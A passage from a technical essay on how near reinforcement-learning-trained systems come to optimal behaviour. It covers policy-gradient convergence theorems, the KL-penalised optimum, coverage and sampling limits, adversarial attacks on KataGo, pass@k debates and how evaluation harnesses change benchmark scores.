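With a discount of 0.99, the last condition limits the step size to 0.000000125. The theorem also has no deadline.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate. In the one-state case, with a step size of 2/5, the regret after $t$ steps is at most

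$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action at any point in training. If the policy starts by choosing evenly among $K$ actions, the regret is at most $5K^2/t$. They also proved that plain softmax policy gradient cannot do better than a rate of $1/t$ in the long run, so halving the remaining regret takes about twice as many steps. The tiny regrets that step 2 needs when chances to gain power are rare are therefore the slowest to reach.

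### Exact gradients can still be too slow

The constant $c$ can hide very long delays. Mei and colleagues ran the exact algorithm on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best action.

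The formula for the push explains why. At the bad starting point, the average reward is 0.149. The push on the best action is 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, and the push on the second-best is 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038, so the second-best action takes over first. The average reward then rises towards 0.9, which leaves the best action with a small advantage as well as a small probability. For a while its probability even falls, because the second-best action's parameter is growing faster.

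Long sequences of decisions make this much worse. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent starts at one end of a chain of $H+2$ states, and only one of its four actions moves it towards a reward at the other end. If the policy takes that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, then for long enough chains the gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With $H = 1{,}000$ that is below $10^{-119}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, while the policy's return is at least 125 below the best. They point out that algorithms that explore systematically can solve the chain with a reasonable number of samples, so the problem is not inherently hard.

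In this example the agent always starts at the same end of the chain, which violates one of the conditions for convergence. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that softmax policy gradient could be exponentially slow even when all the conditions hold. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved it. They constructed an environment with at most three actions per state, in which training episodes start evenly across the states, the policy begins by choosing evenly among the actions, and the gradients are exact. Bringing the average regret down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1, takes at least

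$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

Their environment is also chain-like, and the policy learns what to do in each main state only after it has learned what to do in earlier ones. If learning one main state takes t steps, learning the state two places later takes at least on the order of t^1.5 steps. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, the next in that series about 5.6 million, and the one after that about 13 billion.

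Li and colleagues designed this environment to be difficult, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. Changing the algorithm also helps. Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, so when the gradients are exact, actions no longer get smaller updates just because they are rare. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, however many states there are. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, and the method comes within 1 point of the best return in at most 20,000 steps. PPO, a widely used algorithm, builds on this method. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes how adding a penalty that grows as any action's probability approaches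 zero keeps the number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

### What survives in large networks

Large networks trained on sampled data violate nearly every condition:

| Condition | In the training of a large network |
|---|---|
| A separate parameter for each action in each state | All situations share the same parameters |
| Exact gradients | Estimates from a limited batch of samples |
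| Episodes can start in every state | Training prompts cover a tiny part of the possible inputs |
| Unlimited steps | Engineers stop the run |

Theorists have made the most progress on sampling. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) points out that the theorems for exact gradients do not apply to sampled ones, and proves that sampled gradients converge to the optimum in the one-state case. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. Both guarantees apply in the limit, so they do not rule out a policy missing a rare action for a very long time.

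Shared parameters are a bigger problem, because an update that improves a network's behaviour on one prompt also changes its behaviour on others, and may make it worse. A policy with a separate parameter for every action in every state avoids this, since it can improve in one state without changing what it does in another. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that even log-linear policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features, can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima in the worst case. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that such policies converge when there is only one state, provided the features meet certain conditions. These results don't cover deep networks, which also learn their features during training.

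The condition on starting states matters most for behaviour in new situations. Mei and colleagues give an example in which every state leads only back to itself, so each state is a separate problem. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for it is zero and the policy there does not change. In a network with shared parameters, training on other states can still change behaviour in the missing state, but without any reward from that state to correct it.

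Convergence theorems guarantee that policy gradient approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the objective is smooth, the gradient estimates are right on average and the step sizes are suitable. That point may be the optimum, a lower peak or a plateau.

The other guarantee allows for an imperfect network and limited data. Agarwal and colleagues bound the regret of natural policy gradient after $T$ steps, for log-linear policies and up to constant factors, by

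$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}} + D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} \;+\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}.$$

Only the second term disappears with enough training. In the first term, $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error from limited data, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the error from features that cannot express the true values. $\kappa$ depends on how well the data cover the different features, and $D$ measures how poorly the training states cover the states the best policy visits. If training rarely reaches those states, $D$ is large, and even a small approximation error can allow a large regret. Value iteration with approximate values can also magnify errors, in the worst case by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount of 0.99.

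These are upper limits on regret, and a network could do much better than they guarantee, so measurements are needed to find out how far trained systems actually fall short. Under these theorems, a proof that the training algorithm converges is not enough to show that the trained system is near-optimal.

### The optimum of the loss

Even perfect optimisation leads only to the optimum of the loss, and the KL penalty in RLHF, which engineers add partly as protection against a flawed reward, moves that optimum. To find out where it goes, write the objective for a single prompt as

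$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the unique best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response that the reference policy never gives therefore has zero probability under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

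If the reference policy gives the two actions in the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of the better action rise by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148, from 1:99 to about 3:2. The exactly optimal policy still picks the worse action 40% of the time.

| Policy | Chance of the better action | Average reward | KL divergence from the reference | Reward minus penalty |
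|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Optimum with the penalty | 60% | 0.800 | 2.09 | 0.591 |
| Always the better action | 100% | 1.000 | 4.61 | 0.539 |

The policy that maximises reward scores 0.539 on the penalised objective, below the optimum of 0.591. If training began with that policy, gradient ascent on the penalised objective would lower the reward it earns.

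The reference policy matters as much as $\beta$. If it chose evenly between the two actions, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would pick the worse action only 0.7% of the time.

Using a reference policy that gives every action equal probability is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. Mei and colleagues found that this bonus makes training converge much faster, with the error shrinking exponentially instead of as $1/t$, but to a policy that still sometimes takes worse actions. They suggest turning the bonus off partway through training, or gradually weakening it.

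Some theorists include the penalty in their definition of regret. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines regret relative to the policy that scores best once the penalty is included. By that measure, the policy in the middle row of the table has zero regret, although it earns 0.2 less reward than it could.

### What a language model already samples

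In the one-state example, the outcome depended entirely on the policy's starting probability. A language model's actions are whole responses, and there are so many that a model choosing at random would almost never produce a correct one. Reinforcement learning is practical only because pretraining has already made some good responses reasonably likely, a condition theorists call coverage.

Foster and colleagues measure coverage by how many times more probable a response is under the best penalised policy than under the reference policy, taking the response for which this ratio is greatest. In the two-action example, the coefficient is 0.60/0.01 = 60. They prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to

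$$\min\big\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\,\big\},$$

where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is this coefficient and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.

Their result distinguishes the number of responses drawn from the number marked. For a method that simply samples from its current policy, both may have to grow in proportion to the coefficient. A method that deliberately seeks out informative responses can need far fewer marks, but it still has to do the computation. If the good response is one in a billion, such a method can reduce the human grading but not the computation. The proofs cover models in which only the last layer changes. Foster and colleagues defend this simplification with some evidence that fine-tuning often behaves this way.

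Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, use a similar simplification and assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the starting model produces that response with probability $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient can raise the probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$. This is the same sum as in the two-action example. (The full expression also has logarithmic factors and a factor for how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones.)

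When $\alpha$ is no better than chance, the learner may have to search through a number of responses that grows exponentially with their length. If each token is chosen from 100 possibilities, there are $10^{20}$ possible 10-token responses, and a reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish a response with nine correct tokens from one with none. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm that sees only such rewards can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

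A model's average success rate can hide the problem, because a few very hard prompts may account for most of the remaining errors. Suppose the starting model solves 95% of prompts fairly often but solves the other 5% only one time in a billion. Reaching an error rate of about 5% then takes relatively few checks, but getting well below it could take billions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics problems before and after post-training. Post-training raised the likelihood of correct answers across most of the range of difficulty, but on the hardest problems both versions had an estimated likelihood of zero. That fits the theory, though an estimate of zero can also mean that correct answers were too rare to detect.

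Rewarding each correct step avoids this barrier. If a checker can confirm after every token that the response is correct so far, the learner needs to find only one token at a time. In the example with 10 tokens and 100 possibilities for each, the search falls from the order of $10^{20}$ checks to 1,000. But such a checker is easy to define only because the theory assumes one correct response. A real proof can begin in many ways, and it may be hard to tell early which will work.

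Assuming a single correct answer also often overstates the barrier, because a correct program can be written in thousands of ways and their probabilities add up. Training on easier problems may also make correct answers to harder ones more likely, so $\alpha$ may rise during training. The worst-case proofs show that this cannot always happen, but not how often it does.

A lower pretraining loss does not necessarily mean better coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ relative to its training data $\pi_D$ as

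$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. A low value is good, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed, provided that the data themselves contain enough good responses. The usual pretraining loss averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can improve on common responses while rare but valuable ones become rarer. In their experiments on a reasoning task with graphs, the KL divergence from the data kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. They are more cautious about reinforcement learning, for which they describe some form of coverage as "thought to be necessary".

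Outside language models, the same difficulty arises for policies that first learn by imitating a demonstrator. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) calculates that if the learner takes the demonstrator's actions with only a fraction $\gamma$ of the demonstrator's probability, it may need $1/\gamma$ times as many samples to encounter them. (Here $\gamma$ is not the discount.)

This supports the view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes as prominent, that reinforcement learning mostly increases the probability of successful behaviours that the starting model already produces occasionally. The paper also cites evidence that changing the pretraining data changes which behaviours reinforcement learning amplifies. Two models trained on the same reward with the same algorithm can therefore behave differently, which would not happen if both reached a unique optimum.

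### When checking is easier than answering

If reinforcement learning depends so heavily on the starting model, it's not obvious why developers use it on human preferences. They could skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the pairs of responses that people compared, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas online methods keep sampling new ones from the policy during training.

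*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes the puzzle precise. A reward model trained on human comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and sampling from the policy adds none. The paper proves that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and optimisation is perfect, the online and offline routes have the same optimum. (The version of the theorem with a reference policy needs a further assumption, that the policy class contains the unrestricted optimum.)

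Experiments on summarising Reddit posts gave a different result. Both routes used the same comparisons, starting model, loss function and training settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. GPT-4o then judged how often each model's summaries beat summaries written by people:

| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 2.8-billion-parameter model |
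|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline training raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so additional training steps alone did not close the gap.

The paper tests several explanations and finds most support for one based on the difference between checking a solution and producing one. In Sudoku, for example, a few rules are enough to check a completed grid, but filling one in takes a much more complicated procedure. Someone who sees pairs of grids labelled better and worse might work out the rules from fairly few examples, and could then use them to practise. Learning to solve puzzles directly from such pairs would take many more. Similarly, a reward model can learn a fairly simple test from the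 comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks only for policies that do well on that test. This narrows the search, so more can be learned from the same data.

The paper does not claim to have ruled out the other explanations, and summaries judged by one language model are a narrow test. The explanation also concerns a reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons. When the reward comes from running a program or checking a proof, each new score adds information that the original data did not contain, which gives online training a further advantage.

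Easy checking still doesn't help with responses the model never produces. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a good summary, 25 attempts will fail to produce one 78% of the time, and the reward model can only rank the 25 summaries it is given.

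## How close trained systems come to the optimum

Nobody can calculate a chatbot's regret, so researchers have studied small tasks whose optimum they can compute, and larger systems for which they can at least show that a better policy exists. The results range from almost no regret to losing nearly every game.

Much of that range comes from differences in $\Lambda$, the distribution of situations. Average-case regret in training is the average over the situations that training produced. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across a stated set of situations. Researchers can also measure regret in situations that training did not cover. Low average regret in training is weak evidence of low regret on the other two measures. For example, the mouse had almost no regret in training because it ran to the corner where the cheese usually was.

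### Small tasks with a known optimum

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that training can reach the optimum. In its simplest task, each episode uses a new coin with a bias drawn from a fixed distribution. A neural network sees the flips one at a time and predicts the chance of heads before each. Its parameters stay fixed during the episode, so it can learn about the coin only through its memory. Training a network on many such episodes so that it learns how to learn is called meta-learning.

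If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

This prediction is Bayes-optimal: it has the lowest expected loss given the flips so far and the distribution of coins. After three heads in four flips, it is 67%. Another task uses coins that mostly favour tails and land heads one time in six on average. For these coins, the best prediction is $(h+1)/(n+6)$, or 40% after the same four flips.

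Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 14 tasks and describe them as "virtually indistinguishable" from Bayes-optimal agents. Ten of the tasks were about prediction. In the other four, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to balance trying both against playing the one that looked better. Episodes lasted 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes. On the prediction tasks, they measured the KL divergence between the networks' predictions and the optimal agent's. On the slot machines, they compared rewards, because several different policies can be optimal. The ten runs differed early in training and then converged.

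Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained networks with those of the optimal agent. Translating a network's states into the optimal agent's states preserved the outputs well, but the reverse translation sometimes failed. They suspect that the networks keep unnecessary information. For example, the optimal agent only counts heads and tails, while a network may also store their order.

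These tasks are tiny, and the networks had enough memory for them. Networks given only the last few steps as input did much worse. Mikulik and colleagues state that their conclusion holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and that either condition may fail in more complex cases.

A policy that is optimal for one distribution can also be poor for another. Suppose an agent that is optimal for the tails-heavy coins gets a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After 18 heads in 20 flips, it still predicts only a 73% chance of heads, whereas the agent for evenly spread coins predicts 86%. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, while people tend to behave differently when they notice that they lack knowledge. Designers who want a cautious agent therefore won't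 necessarily get one by training it to the optimum.

### When missing the optimum helps

Networks can also do better in new situations because they have not reached the training optimum. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on fixed collections of tasks. In one version, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next.

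The study compared the networks with two ideal predictors. A memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of the training urns and infers which one. A generalising predictor allows for any mix of colours. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and 10% black, the other with 10% red and 90% black. After six red balls and four black ones, the memorising predictor puts almost all its probability on the first urn, and so gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it 58%. The memorising predictor does better in training, because every urn is one of those two. If the balls came from a new urn with 60% red balls, the generalising predictor's estimate would be much closer to the true probability.

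The memorising predictor almost always has the lower training loss, but when the collection contained many tasks, the networks behaved like the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, they behaved like the generalising predictor early in training and like the memorising predictor later. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression and in a classification task.

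Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. They model the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising as

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. $\Delta K^\beta$ is shorthand for the penalty on its extra complexity, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. At first the penalty dominates, so the network favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The first term grows with training and eventually overtakes the penalty. The switch happens when $\eta = 0$, which gives

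$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the advantage in loss would make the switch take four times as long. With enough tasks, the two predictors make nearly the same predictions, so $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the network may never switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some of their results and then used them to predict the networks' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. Comparing predictions with outputs gave a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for linear regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

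They call this behaviour rational because it is the best response to the data for a learner with a built-in preference for simple solutions. But the objective it optimises includes that preference, so it differs from the loss the engineers specified. With a flexible enough penalty, nearly any behaviour could count as optimal, much as any behaviour can be explained by any reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's work, given a suitable planner. The accurate predictions for conditions outside the fit answer this worry well, at least for these tasks. The complexity estimate is cruder, because it comes from running ordinary compression software on the code and data for each predictor.

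*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a different reason why a strategy can appear and then fade. It studies a task that a network could solve using either the context or facts stored in its parameters. Training ended with a hybrid of the two. The strategy that relied on context appeared for a while even though another strategy eventually outperformed it, which the paper attributes to cooperation between strategies as they develop. Under either explanation, the policy engineers get depends on when they stop training.

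### Falsehoods from a well-fitted model

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that good optimisation can produce a chatbot's false statements, which people often take as a sign that its training fell short. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $x$ from the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that all of this text is true.

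Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Any language model can double as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Test this classifier on an equal mix of statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors, and let $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ be the share it gets wrong. Then the share of errors in the text that the model generates satisfies

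$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The proof covers both kinds of classifier mistake. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$ and so will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects many true statements, much of the training text lies below that threshold. A well-calibrated model must generate about as much text from below the threshold, and there are too few true statements there to account for all of it, so some of it must be false.

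The quantity $\delta$ measures calibration as the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. Gradient descent tends to make $\delta$ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale all probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss at $s=1$ has size exactly $\delta$. So when $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that change cannot be at a local minimum.

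For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues can say roughly how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some terms that matter for small datasets. With $N$ training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is

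$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N}.$$

This comes to about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

The theorem does not apply to a model that matches the true distribution exactly. Such a model would have the lowest possible loss and, assuming the training text is true, would never state a falsehood, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would also make no errors, but its loss would be very high. The errors therefore come from fitting limited data well under a loss that rewards matching text and has no separate term for truth.

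Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above $t$. At $t = 0.9$, the deduction would be 9 points.

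The paper argues that incentives explain why false statements persist after later training, but it does not test this by training models under different scoring rules. Its pretraining result is proved, but only for averages over the training distribution, so a model can have a low average loss and still make confident errors at a steady rate.

### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

The contrast between average-case and worst-case performance is clearest in Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched possible continuations, and training adjusted its network to predict the moves that the search ranked highest.

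Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

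Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with that rule in place. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Against KataGo with 10 million search steps, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

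The adversary loses to amateurs, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

A perfect player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against any opponent (counting a draw as half a win). If KataGo wins only 3% of its games against the adversary under the same arrangement, its worst-case regret, which game theorists call exploitability, is at least 0.47. It could be higher, since a better adversary might win more. KataGo's regret against normal opponents could still be tiny, because they almost never play the way the adversary does.

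*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions with rings to its training, and the original adversary had stopped winning. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional architecture caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

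| Defence | Search steps per move by the defended program | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (original attack) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
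| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries and different amounts of search, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Even 512 search steps is above the level at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. The 91% in the second row came from an adversary that used a new trick to get KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other adversaries used variations of the ring, which look alike to human players and are no harder for them to defend against.

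The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But attacks still took relatively little compute. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat, and training the one in the 42% row took 26%. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suspect self-play causes the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too and a program in self-play only ever meets an opponent with the same weaknesses.

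Go should be a favourable case, since players have few options on each turn and the training was competitive throughout. The test was also unusually demanding, because the opponent had millions of games in which to look for a mistake. This is the relevant test for a system that people will deliberately attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system fails with ordinary users.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

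No adversary can reveal how much better a language model could be at mathematics. One available yardstick is what the same model achieves when it has many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and researchers average this over a set of problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when given a single attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when given a large number of attempts.

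Reinforcement learning can raise a model's expected reward while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If reinforcement learning then makes it solve 80% of the problems every time and the rest never, its pass@1 rises to 80%, but its pass@256 falls to 80%.

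Yue and colleagues treat the base model's score when given many attempts as a rough ceiling, and find that six popular algorithms all remain far below it. They report that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. This matches the previous section's theory of sampling, in which reinforcement learning can amplify only what the model sometimes does.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide variety of tasks, and periodically reset the reference policy so that the KL penalty did not hold the model near its starting point. The trained model outperformed its base model across a range of values of $k$, and solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it was given. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues (2025) reply that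 reinforcement learning does add some correct answers that were out of the base model's reach, but generally loses more than it adds when the model is allowed many attempts.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure what a model can do. In a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and finds that by this measure reinforcement learning does extend what the models can do. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that never succeeds in these experiments often just succeeds too rarely for them to detect.

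Much of the dispute is over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. The more useful result for regret is that base models given many attempts solve more problems than their trained versions do in one. This suggests that the training algorithms could have obtained more reward, though a single network might not be able to give all of those successful answers on the first try.

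Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how performance levels off. In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time in total, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $C$ is the compute spent, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, $B$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $A$ is the plateau. With $R_0=20\%$, $A=60\%$, $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=1{,}000$ GPU-hours, the model reaches a pass rate of 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 9,000 and 59.6% after 99,000.

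Some changes to the training recipe altered the plateau, while others mainly altered how quickly the model approached it. If two recipes start from the same model and one levels off higher, the lower plateau was not the best the network could do. A flat training curve therefore doesn't show that a policy is near-optimal. The higher plateau may not be the optimum either, since it is only the limit of a curve fitted to one recipe.

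### One model with two scores

All these measurements score the trained network alone, but when a system acts over many steps, the surrounding software also affects its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using two harnesses, the programs that pass each game to the model and send back its moves.

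ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two best scores came at different reasoning effort settings, but the gap was large at every setting. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and 35.2% and 96.7% with effort set to "none".

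OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI says it trains its models with that reasoning retained, so the official harness tested the model under conditions unlike its training. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the point.

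The harness determines what the model observes, so a system with the same parameters but a different memory follows a different policy. Comparing scores across harnesses is therefore misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

The higher score is still impressive evidence of performance in new situations. But ARC-AGI-3 scores a player's number of moves against a human baseline, and a perfect player might need fewer moves than people do, so the score does not show that Astra is within 0.1% of the optimum. The games are also deterministic and have definite goals, and ARC Prize itself notes that much of the real world is not like this.

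### Average case, worst case and new situations

| Evidence | Standard of comparison | Average case in training | Worst case | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
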